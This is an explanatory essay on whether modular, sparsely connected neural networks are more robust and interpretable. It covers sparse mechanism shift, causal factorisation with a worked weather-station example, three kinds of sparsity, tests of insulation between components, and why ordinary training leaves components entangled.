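# Independent, sparsely connected components in neural networks: do they bring robustness and interpretability?

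## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them on examples until the program's outputs are correct. In most networks nearly every number has some influence on nearly every output. Since at least the early 1990s, some researchers have argued for instead building networks from parts that work largely on their own, with few links between them. They expect such a network to fail less when conditions change and to be easier for people to understand.

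Balls moving in a box illustrate where the idea comes from. Most of the time, each ball's next position depends only on its own position and velocity. When two balls collide, predicting the motion of either one requires information about both. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, use this example to argue that knowledge about the world comes in separable pieces. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built a network of separate modules, trained it on four bouncing balls and tested it on six to eight.

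Suppose someone swaps one of four balls for a sticky one, which loses speed as it rolls. Between collisions, the other three roll exactly as before. If a predictor has a separate part for each ball, only the sticky ball's part becomes inaccurate. In a predictor that mixes information about all four balls in all of its numbers, the sticky ball's odd movement can also make the forecasts for the other three less accurate, and retraining to fix one forecast may make the others worse.

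1. **The world.** The world contains many *mechanisms*, processes that each produce one variable from its causes, and these are nearly independent: finding out that one ball is sticky gives no information about the next. When conditions change, usually only a few mechanisms have changed. The name for this second half is the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis.
2. **The match.** A network can have components that match those mechanisms, such as one component for each ball.
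3. **Insulation.** Matched components are insulated from one another. The component for the red ball keeps doing its job when the component for the blue ball changes, or when the blue ball does something strange.
4. **Robustness.** Insulation confines the damage from a change to the few components whose mechanisms have changed, so the network as a whole loses little performance.
5. **Interpretability.** A person can study a component with one job and few links by itself, and so can come to understand the network one component at a time.

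The first step is a claim about the world alone, and robustness depends on it. Goyal and Bengio point out that if new data can differ from the training data in any way at all, we can't infer how well a network will do on them, so we have to assume something about how the two are related. Sparse mechanism shift, whose formal version comes from the study of causation, is one such assumption, and it can be false in a particular case. For example, if someone tilts the box, all four balls roll differently at once, and a network with one component per ball has four faulty components.

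Step 2 is only the claim that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, distinguish structural modularity, where a designer divides the network into separate parts, from functional modularity, where the parts have taken on restricted, reusable roles. Functional modularity has to emerge in training, and they judge that structural modularity does not reliably produce it.

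A component can also match its mechanism without being insulated. For example, it could forecast only the red ball but take in the state of every ball at every moment. It would match its mechanism on the training data, but its forecast might go wrong the first time the blue ball behaved oddly.

### Weights, activations and training

The basic element of a network is the *neuron*, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's *activation*. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a function that turns any negative sum into zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 then give an activation of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Inputs of 3 and 2 give a sum of −0.5, which the function turns into zero, so the unit is inactive. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

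*Gradient descent* is the usual way to train a network. It shows the network a few frames of the video, compares its forecast of the next frame with the real one and computes the error. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and moves all the weights a small step that way. This is repeated many times. A single error can alter every weight that contributed to the forecast, including weights that other forecasts rely on. The basic rule also does not favor weights of exactly zero, though strict separation requires many of them.

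Suppose a network keeps a running summary of the scene in 400 numbers, with a weight from each number to every number, including itself. It has 160,000 weights. To keep four balls fully separate, it needs four blocks of 100 numbers, with nonzero weights only inside the blocks. The blocks contain 4 × 100 × 100 = 40,000 weights, so the other 120,000 must be zero. Goyal and colleagues show that, in general, a fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* of the connections must be zero for *k* independent processes, and this fraction approaches 1 as *k* grows. They conclude that a designer who wants separation should favour it in the architecture rather than rely on an ordinary network to learn it from limited data.

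A *component* is any part of a network treated as a unit, from a single weight or neuron upwards. A *module* is a component that a designer has given its own parameters (weights and other trained numbers), inputs and outputs. A network without modules is *monolithic*. Goyal and colleagues use "mechanism" both for processes in the world and for the modules that model them, and admit in a footnote that this overloads the word. Using "mechanism" only for processes in the world is clearer, because whether the modules match those processes is disputed.

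A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it is used on. The sticky ball is one example, and the extra balls in the test with six to eight balls are another. *Robustness* is how little performance falls under some stated change, which may be a distribution shift, random noise, or an input that an adversary designed to cause an error. The five steps apply most directly to shifts that affect few mechanisms, and much less to noise that covers the whole picture and reaches every component.

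Researchers often use *ablation* to learn what a component contributes: they disable it and see how the model's behaviour changes. They either set the component's activation to zero or fix it at its average value, so that it no longer carries information about the input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set activations to zero in a small language model trained on children's stories. Given a sentence about a hungry boy who went looking for something to do, the model put a probability of 0.98 on "eat" as the next word. It kept 95% of that probability when every neuron except 11 was set to zero, and about 20% when only those 11 were set to zero. The 11 neurons and the connections between them form a *circuit*, a small set of components that carries out one behaviour.

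An ablation provides evidence about a component's role on the inputs tested. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as a test of whether a component matters for a behaviour "on a specified distribution", and a component that does nothing on ordinary inputs may matter a good deal after the input distribution shifts.

In language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which limits what can be learned by ablating single neurons. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "past tense" or "loud noise") than it has neurons. Each feature is then spread over several neurons, each neuron takes part in several features, and features that share neurons interfere with each other. Korznikov and colleagues observed this mixing in a controlled experiment. They trained a denser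 layer to imitate one whose neurons mostly had clear, single meanings, and found that each neuron in the imitation combined about 150 of the original neurons. For large language models in general, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can take on several meanings even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

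Superposition can undermine both step 3 and step 5. If the red ball and the blue ball share neurons, a change to one disturbs the other, and none of those neurons makes sense by itself.

### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparsely connected" can mean several things, and people often cite research on one to support claims about another. *Weight sparsity* means that most connection weights are exactly zero. *Activation sparsity* means that only a few components are active on any one input. *Interaction sparsity* means that each component exchanges information with only a few others.

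A toy network of four units shows how they differ. Each unit takes the same 100 pixels as input, along with the latest activations of the other three. The network has 400 weights from the pixels and 12 between the units, 412 in all.

In the first version of the network, each unit keeps only one pixel weight, and all 12 weights between units stay. Only 16 of the 412 weights are non-zero, so 96% are zero, yet every unit still exchanges information with every other, and all four can be active on every image. The second version has all 412 weights and a rule that only the unit with the largest sum keeps its activation. Three of the four units are inactive on any given image, but the active unit differs between images, so over time each unit sends its activation to all the others. The third version drops the rule and keeps every pixel weight, but the units exchange information only in pairs, which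 leaves 4 of the 12 weights between them. In this version, 98% of the weights are non-zero and all four units are active, but each exchanges information with only one other.

| Toy network | Non-zero weights | Units active on one image | Partners for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity only | 16 of 412 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Activation sparsity only | 412 of 412 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Interaction sparsity only | 404 of 412 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

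Interactions can also be sparse in time. Two components may be linked but pass information only occasionally, just as balls affect each other only when they collide.

Real networks differ in the same ways. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI. At the extreme, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero, and 1 activation in 4 was non-zero. Korznikov and colleagues did not limit the number of non-zero weights, but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. Both groups could describe their networks as sparse to about one part in a thousand, but the first would be counting weights and the second active neurons.

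The largest sparse networks in everyday use are sparse in activation only. In a *mixture of experts*, a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token (a word or piece of a word) and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a model with 128 experts that uses four for each token. V4-Pro, a model from DeepSeek (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them, or about 3%, for each token. The other 97% are ordinary nonzero weights that other tokens may use, so Gao and colleagues class mixtures of experts as weight-dense. Korznikov and colleagues also cite evidence that the units active in such models still respond to several unrelated things, so the word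 "expert" overstates how specialized the sub-networks are.

In practice, the three kinds of sparsity are harder to separate than in the toy network. When Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, some of the activations also became sparser as a side effect. An experiment meant to vary one kind of sparsity may therefore vary two, and it takes some care to tell which one caused the result.

### Robustness and interpretability as separate conclusions

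Steps 4 and 5 are separate conclusions with different requirements, although people often present robustness and interpretability together. Robustness requires shifts to affect few mechanisms. Interpretability doesn't, because a person could study four insulated components one at a time even if every shift changed all four balls. It does require each component to be simple enough inside for a person to follow, which isn't necessary for robustness. For example, four well-insulated modules with a million tangled weights each might handle the sticky ball very well, even though nobody could explain how any of them worked.

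A circuit can be interpretable without being robust. Gao and colleagues analyzed one that determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, with a high average indicating that one list is inside another. The researchers understood the circuit well enough to predict how it would fail. A very long list dilutes the average, which causes the full network, not only the isolated circuit, to leave out the second bracket. Comparable dense models made the same mistake.

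This does not refute step 4, because the long list makes the bracket counter itself fail, and insulation is only meant to protect the *other* components. It does show that a component people understand in detail can still fail on an input slightly outside the usual range. Evidence that a sparse network is easy to understand is therefore not evidence that it is robust, and the two claims need separate tests.

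## Independent mechanisms in the world

The economist Herbert Simon gave an early version of step 1. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

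Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Over a few hours, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over days, the rooms affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens. In a table of how fast heat flows between every pair of cubicles, the large numbers form blocks, one for each room, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or small.

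Very few possible systems have this pattern. Simon argues that such systems are nevertheless common in nature, because complex things have to develop from simpler ones that are already stable. He illustrates this with two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and have a 1% chance of being interrupted at each part. An unfinished assembly falls to pieces when its maker puts it down. The first watchmaker builds each watch in one go and succeeds about 44 times in a million attempts. The second makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts and completes nine in ten of them. Simon estimates that the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

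Simon generalises this into an "empty world hypothesis" that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things". He also concedes that systems without this structure might be too complicated for people to notice or understand, in which case the world would look more decomposable than it is. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of the paper, thinks Simon is a little optimistic because the connections that cut across the parts are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict in general.

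### Independent mechanisms, dependent variables

Near-decomposability is about how strongly the parts of a system affect each other, while the modern version of step 1 is about the rules by which they do so. Suppose a builder replaces one thin partition in Simon's building with brick. Heat now flows more slowly between two cubicles, which changes temperatures elsewhere in the room. But heat still crosses each of the other partitions at the same rate per degree of difference. The partitions are therefore independent of each other, even though the temperatures are strongly dependent.

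Economists were already working with this idea in the 1940s, when Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation in a model of the economy leaves the other equations intact. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, trace that history and state the idea for machine learning. They treat each variable as the output of a function of its direct causes and some random noise. If the noise terms are independent, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, the *causal factorisation*:

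P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

Each factor describes one mechanism. The *principle of independent causal mechanisms* is that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another.

Their example is weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but the physics that makes high places cold is about the same in both. In an invented country, half the stations are high. A high station is cold with probability 0.9 and a low one with probability 0.2. The overall probability of cold is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and 0.45/0.55, or 82%, of the cold stations are high. A second invented country has the same physics, but only a fifth of its stations are high.

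| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal description** | | |
| High | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cold, given high | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cold, given low | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Reverse description** | | |
| Cold | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| High, given cold | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| High, given warm | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Both descriptions give the same probability for every combination of altitude and temperature. In the causal description only the altitude factor has changed, so anyone who had learned the temperature factor in the first country could keep using it, whereas every number in the reverse description is different.

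The information half of the principle also fails in the reverse description. Learning that a fifth of a country's stations are high gives no information about how cold those stations are. But someone who knows the physics and sees the share of cold stations fall to 0.34 can calculate, without looking at any altitudes, that the probability that a cold station is high is now 0.53.

The principle requires the mechanisms to be independent, but not the variables. Schölkopf and colleagues note that many variables in a causal system will be dependent even if all of its mechanisms are independent. Altitude and temperature are strongly dependent here, since a high station is 4.5 times as likely to be cold as a low one.

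"Toward Causal Representation Learning" uses the principle of independent causal mechanisms to argue that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the causal factors, which it calls the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. But independence alone does not imply this. Suppose ten mechanisms change independently of each other, each with probability 0.1. On average, one changes. If the probability is 0.9, nine change on average, even though the mechanisms are just as independent. The hypothesis therefore also requires the assumption that most mechanisms stay the same most of the time.

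### An exact version of independence

Schölkopf and colleagues use compression to define what it means for one mechanism to give no information about another. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their descriptions together saves no space compared with compressing them separately. This definition is hard to use in practice because no program can find the shortest description in general. Independence is also hard to define statistically, because statisticians usually assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption each mechanism is a constant, so it can't be correlated with anything.

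Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022) get around this in *Causal de Finetti* by looking at many environments, such as many countries. Within a country, the order in which we list the stations carries no information, which makes the data *exchangeable*. Exchangeable data need not be independent. If the first five stations are high, the country is probably mountainous, and the sixth is likely to be high as well. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no values behaves as if a hidden number θ were first drawn at random, and each value were then drawn independently, with probability θ of being a yes. Here θ is the country's share of high stations.

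Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs of values, such as altitude (x) and temperature (y). They add one condition: given the altitudes of the first *n* stations, the altitude of the next station gives no further information about the first *n* temperatures. If this holds for every *n*, there must be two hidden quantities. One is θ, and the other, ψ, sets the chance of cold at each altitude. The probability of the whole data set then takes the form

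P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ P(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) P(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

where μ and ν are separate probability distributions for θ and ψ, which makes the two statistically independent. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, restate the theorem as an equivalence, so the independence of θ and ψ also implies the condition on the data. "Knowing one mechanism gives no information about another" thereby becomes an exact statement that data can contradict.

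We can apply the condition to the two countries in the table. Suppose half of all countries are like the first and half like the second, and we pick two stations from the same country without knowing which kind it is. If station 1 is high, it is cold with probability 0.9, whatever the altitude of station 2. When we swap the roles of altitude and temperature, station 2 does matter. If station 1 is cold, it is high with probability 0.74 when station 2 is also cold and 0.68 when station 2 is warm, because a second cold station makes it more likely that the country is mountainous. The condition holds only from altitude to temperature, which identifies altitude as the cause. We can't learn this from a single country, however many stations it has.

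In simulations with up to 4,000 environments and two data points per environment, Guo and colleagues found the right causal direction almost every time once they had enough environments. Their identification result required both θ and ψ to vary between environments, but Reizinger and colleagues show that for two variables, it is enough for either to vary. The proofs in *Causal de Finetti* cover variables with finitely many categories, and its method for finding causes assumes that no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables. A real data set may also fail the condition, so the theorem does not establish whether actual mechanisms are independent.

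### Finding causes by counting changes

Sparse shifts can also help identify the direction of causation. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove that if either factor of the causal description changes, both factors of the reverse description change, unless effects happen to cancel exactly. The table shows this for a change in altitudes, and the same holds for a change in the physics. If a warmer climate lowers the probability of cold at high stations from 0.9 to 0.7, the share of cold stations falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the probability of high given cold falls from 0.82 to 0.78. Both factors of the reverse description have changed, although only one factor of the causal description has. But if the mix of altitudes and the physics both change, two factors change in each description, and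 comparing the number of changes doesn't show which direction is causal.

With more variables, there are more candidate diagrams of what causes what. Perry and colleagues give each candidate a *Mechanism Shift Score*, which is the number of its factors that differ between two environments, added up over every pair of environments. They prove that no other diagram can score lower than the true one. If each mechanism sometimes changes and sometimes doesn't, then with enough environments the true diagram very probably scores lower than all the other candidates that can't be told apart from it using data from a single environment.

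The number of environments needed depends on how sparse the shifts are. For two variables whose mechanisms each differ between any two environments with probability ρ, their theorem shows that the chance of success is at least 1 − 2(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^*m*, where *m* is half the number of environments. If ρ is 0.5, 20 environments guarantee a chance of about 89%. If ρ is 0.9, the same guarantee requires 62 environments. It also requires 62 if ρ is 0.1, because the environments then rarely differ and there is little to compare.

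In simulations with six variables, comparing environments two at a time let the score recover the whole diagram as the researchers added environments. A rival method that pooled all the environments recovered no more than it could have from one, because nearly every mechanism changes somewhere in a large enough pool. Perry and colleagues also applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions. Most of the arrows it produced matched the accepted network, and the mismatches were among proteins where the literature is ambiguous about direction. This result is encouraging but only modest evidence that shifts are sparse in nature, because experimenters can design laboratory conditions to change only a few mechanisms.

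### Objections to sparse shifts

Perry and colleagues call sparse mechanism shift "a hypothesis regarding causal systems, not a fact", and say that it is not easy to verify. Goyal and Bengio's point that some assumption is needed supports this hypothesis no more than any other assumption that would serve the same purpose. The hypothesis is also hard to refute with counterexamples because of how it is worded. Schölkopf and colleagues say that *small* changes *tend* to be sparse, so one large change that affects everything does not refute it.

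A more difficult objection is that whether a change is sparse depends on the variables used to describe it. If someone walks around a chair while filming it, nearly every pixel changes. If the variables are instead the chair, the lighting and the camera's position, only the camera's position changes. The altitude example has the same problem. If "high" means anything above 1,000 metres, and one country's high stations sit at 1,100 metres while another's sit at 3,000, the probability of cold given "high" will differ between the countries, although the physics is the same. With such a crude category, a difference in altitude looks like a difference in how altitude affects temperature.

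Perry and colleagues accept the point and place descriptions on a scale. At one end are the microscopic laws of physics, which never shift. At the other are descriptions with so few variables, and so many missing causes, that every mechanism shifts. They expect sparse shifts somewhere in between, and suggest that the description with the fewest shifts may be the best one to use. This is a reasonable way to choose variables, but it weakens the hypothesis as a prediction. Unless we fix the variables before testing it, we can always blame a dense shift on a bad choice of variables, and no observation can count against the hypothesis.

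Some shifts do affect many mechanisms at once, like tilting the box of balls. Simon noticed something similar in economies, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors. One response is to add the common cause as a variable. If the box's angle is an input to each ball's mechanism, a tilt changes only the angle, and the four rules of motion stay the same. This helps a predictor only if its training data included boxes at different angles, or if it acquired the relevant physics some other way. Perry and colleagues respond that when many mechanisms change, often only a few change enough to detect. Their method can still work in that case, but a predictor's many small errors can add up.

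### Do causal features transfer better?

If the mechanism that produces an outcome stays the same across domains, a model that predicts the outcome from its causes should still predict well in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set had natural domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. They trained models on some domains and tested them both on those domains and on one left out of training.

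For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to sort the features. They labelled a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set, "arguably causal", added features that plausibly affect the outcome. Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, four were causal (education, sex, marital status and former smoking), and the arguably causal set had 17, including obesity and diet. Six features, such as high blood pressure, were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them. Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models using many learning methods.

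In all 16 tasks, the models trained on every feature had the best accuracy in both familiar and new domains, to within the error bars. Their accuracy also fell less between the two than that of models trained on causal features, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only in the hospital mortality task, because the model gave the most common answer for every patient. Nastl and Hardt could run methods designed to find stable causal relationships in eight tasks, and in all eight these methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

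They trained another 468,000 models to check whether a few mislabelled features could explain the result. The one oddity was in data from an online mathematics tutor, where models transferred better without the feature that recorded which skill a question tested, even though that feature is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them, even though the altitude table implies they should be unreliable. The table also suggests an explanation, which is that an unstable relationship can still be worth using if the shift isn't too large. Suppose we guess a station's altitude from its temperature, with the rule "cold means high, warm means low". The rule is right for 85% of stations in the first country. In the second, the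 probability of high given cold drops to 0.53, but that is still above a half, so the rule is still the best available. It is right for 82% of stations, compared with 80% for always guessing "low". The rule loses only in a much flatter country, such as one where 10% of stations are high. There it is right for 81% of stations, compared with 90% for always guessing "low".

Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory. The theory guarantees that a causal model has the smallest possible worst-case error when the features change, provided that the data include all direct causes of the outcome and the outcome's mechanism stays fixed. Nastl and Hardt doubt that ordinary data meet those conditions. Sometimes the mechanism differs from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. The causal feature sets were also very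 small in some tasks, with five of 7,491 features for hospital mortality. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. So the study is stronger evidence against restricting a model to known causes than it is for unstable mechanisms.

In reply to Nastl and Hardt, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the data sets where causal features did worst in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. The relationship to the outcome changed most between domains for many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, and hardly changed for many of the non-causal ones. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues take this as a sign of mislabelled features or hidden common causes. That may well be right, and it would reconcile the results with the theory. But it also means that people who consulted the research on each task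 could not identify the stable relationships in advance, as anyone relying on the theory would have to do.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the outcome depends on one stable feature and on a group of others whose influence has strength *s*. They trained the models with *s* = 1. The model that used all the features predicted better when tested with *s* = 1, and the model that used only the stable feature predicted better with *s* = −1. If the two sets of features are unrelated, then apart from noise the squared error of the full model is proportional to (1 − *s*)² and that of the restricted model to *s*², so the full model predicts better until the other features have lost half their influence. Machlanski and colleagues call those other features non-causal, but in their formula they help to generate the outcome, so the simulation compares stable and unstable features,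 whatever their causal role.

More recent theory also finds that causal knowledge is most useful when conditions have changed a lot. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why stable predictors so often lose to ordinary training. The available data usually do not reveal which features are stable, and a model restricted to stable features may predict poorly in the domain where it will be used. They then consider someone who has plenty of old data, a few labelled examples from the new domain and several candidate sets of stable features. For linear models, they prove that causal knowledge reliably helps only if the best candidate beats the others by a margin of at least roughly log(*k*)/*n*, for *k* candidates and *n* new examples. A tenth of the margin therefore requires ten times as many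 new examples. Large shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge can help with fewer new examples.

None of these studies tested modular networks, which do not have to discard any inputs. A modular network can use high blood pressure to predict diabetes and still confine the damage when that relationship changes, if its modules are insulated from one another.

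## What it means for one component to be insulated from another

*Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* (2011), written for people who study genes, brains and food webs, points out that fields differ widely in what they mean by "modular" and how they measure it. Insulation is easier to define, because it concerns how a change to one component affects another. In the predictor with one component per ball, A is the blue ball's component and B is the red ball's. An experimenter can do three different things to A, and each gives a separate test of whether B is insulated from A.

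| Kind of insulation | What the experimenter does to A | What B must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Under learning | Retrains A on new data | Give the same outputs as before for the same inputs |
| Under removal | Ablates A | Forecast the red ball as accurately as before |
| Under input change | Shifts A's input or adds noise to it | Keep its output steady |

The last test should count a change in B's output against B only if it makes the output less accurate. If the blue ball is about to hit the red one, for example, B's forecast should change when the blue ball's position does. All three tests give results by degree, since B's error may rise by 1% or by 100%.

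### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose an engineer freezes B's weights and retrains A. B still computes the same function of its inputs, so it passes the learning test. But if A's output is one of those inputs, noise that enters A reaches B, and B fails the input test.

A component can also pass the removal test and fail the input test. For example, A might send B a signal only when the blue ball moves faster than it ever did in training. On ordinary scenes the signal is zero, so ablating A doesn't affect B. But when the blue ball exceeds its training speeds, the signal disrupts the forecast for the red ball.

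A less obvious case is a program that fails only the learning test. Suppose it chooses between three actions and scores each one with a separate network. The networks share no weights, so deleting one or feeding it noise doesn't change the other two scores. A function called *softmax* then converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores are equal, each action has a probability of 1/3. When the first action earns a reward, the usual training rule raises its score in proportion to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and lowers each of the other scores in proportion to 1/3. This changes the other two networks, although the program has learned nothing new about their actions.

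Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) formalize this as *dynamic modularity* in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*. Separate components stay separate only if their updates also give no information about each other, once we know the current network and the data it has just processed. Shared weights violate the condition, and so does the total that softmax divides by. An engineer can check for such shared quantities in a diagram of the training algorithm before training.

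They tested the idea on small tasks in which a program had to choose the right action up to three times in a row. After training the program on one task, they changed the task so that only the last choice was wrong. They compared PPO, a standard method that uses one network for all the actions, with the method that meets the condition. In that method, a separate component bids for each action, and only the winning bidder learns from that step. The bidding method adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, although the two had learned the original task about equally fast. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action also adapted more slowly than the bidding method. It unlearned its first two choices, which were still correct, and then had to learn them again.

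In another experiment, the program learned a second task and then went back to the first. The separate-network version of PPO recovered as quickly as the auction, so separate weights were enough there. These tasks were tiny, and an auction differs from PPO in more than how it isolates updates, so I would not expect a factor of 13.9 elsewhere. The condition also covers only one update at a time, and over many updates each component affects which situations the others learn from.

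For the removal test, Goyal and colleagues trained networks of four or five modules on videos of drifting handwritten digits, then switched off one module at a time. They found that the modules came to depend on each other unless only a few were active at once. With four modules, for example, this happened when three were active at each step but not when two were. They judged this by looking at the predicted frames and gave no error scores, so the evidence is rough, but it suggests that giving modules their own weights is not enough to keep them working when another is removed.

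### Why ordinary training leaves components connected

The network that summarises four balls in 400 numbers can keep them separate only if 75% of its weights are exactly zero. For *k* processes of equal size, the fraction is (*k* − 1)/*k*, because the table of weights has *k*² blocks and only the *k* blocks that connect a process to itself can be nonzero.

Zero weights insulate components more safely than small weights, whose effects can add up. Each number in the red ball's block has 300 incoming weights from the other balls' blocks. Suppose each weight is 0.01 and each activation is randomly 1 or −1. The 300 contributions then mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.01 × √300 ≈ 0.17 in size. If a shift gives all 300 activations the same sign, the sum is 3 in size, which is larger than any single activation. The network also feeds its summary back into itself at every frame, so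 the disturbance can build up.

Gradient descent does little to remove such weights when the leak doesn't add to the error on the training data, because it changes a weight only as far as the change reduces that error.

The count of zeros also assumes that each number in the summary belongs to one ball. A network can instead mix the balls' information in its early layers and separate it later. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) point out in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that such solutions far outnumber modular ones. The two kinds can be equally accurate on the training data.

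The difference is that mixed solutions rely on unwanted terms cancelling. Suppose an output should depend on *x*₁ alone, but the network computes

*y* = *f*(*x*₁) + *h*ₐ − *h*_b

where *h*ₐ and *h*_b are the activations of two units that respond to the blue ball. If the two are equal on every training example, the output is exactly right, and nobody can detect the extra terms by looking at the training error.

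Now suppose both activations are 2, and noise makes each vary independently with a standard deviation of 10%, or 0.2. The variances add, so the output gains an error with a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. A network that computed *f*(*x*₁) directly would not have this error. Noise that moved both units by the same amount would still cancel.

A distribution shift can have the same effect without any noise. For example, *h*ₐ might measure the blue ball's speed from its change in position, while *h*_b measures it from the length of the blur behind it. The two agree as long as the camera stays the same. A new camera with half the exposure time halves the blur, so *h*_b falls from 2 to 1 and the forecast for the red ball is wrong by 1.

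Ablation might not reveal the link. Setting *h*ₐ to zero does reveal it, because the output drops by 2. But if the blue ball's speed hardly varies in the test scenes, *h*ₐ is already close to its average of 2, so fixing it there barely changes the output.

Training does not remove the pair. The extra terms are *w*ₐ*h*ₐ + *w*_b*h*_b, with weights of 1 and −1. Since *h*ₐ and *h*_b are equal in training, only the sum of the two weights affects the error, so weights of 0 and 0, 1 and −1, or 50 and −50 all fit the data perfectly. The gradient is the same for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount and their difference stays at its initial value.

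Engineers often add *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. It would shrink the weights of this idle pair to zero, but it does not help when the mixed units also contribute to the output. For example, a network that passes on *x*₁ and *x*₂ through two hidden units can keep them separate, using four weights of 1 and four of 0. It can also compute 0.71(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and 0.71(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and recombine them into the original values, using eight weights of size 0.71. The squares add up to 4 in both cases (0.71 is 1/√2, rounded), so weight decay penalizes both equally.

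Qian and colleagues show that this holds more generally, and that adding noise of a fixed size to every unit during training amounts to the same penalty. They did get separation in nonlinear networks by adding noise that grows with a unit's activation. So training can favour insulation, but only if someone designs it to.

### When insulated networks still fail

Even if every component passes all three tests perfectly, the whole network may still not be robust, because robustness also depends on which component the shift affects and what the task requires.

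If the blue ball becomes sticky, the forecasts for the other three balls are as good as before. That helps if the score is the average accuracy over all four balls, but not if the task is to catch the blue ball. Working modules are also no help if they all feed into a shared part that fails. Goyal and colleagues used a single decoder to turn the outputs of all their modules into a prediction, and they warn that this decoder can fail in a new environment even if every module still works.

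Other tasks need every component to be right. For example, if a calculation has ten steps, each done by a different component that is right 99% of the time, and the components' errors are independent, the final answer is right about 0.99¹⁰ = 90% of the time. If a shift then lowers one component's accuracy to 50%, the average accuracy of the components falls only from 99% to 94%, but the final answer is right only 46% of the time. Independence is even a disadvantage here, because if the ten components had always made their errors on the same inputs, the answer would have been right 99% of the time before the shift.

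### Components that read other components

A component that takes in another's output can fail even if nothing inside it has changed. Suppose a car's depth model reports every distance 10% too short, and a braking component has learned to brake when the reported distance is 18 metres, which is really 20. If an engineer then corrects the depth model, the braking component will brake at a true 18 metres, two metres too late.

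In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe a common danger in the systems that they and other engineers maintain, which they summarize as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns to fit the errors in its inputs, so silently correcting those errors can harm the model.

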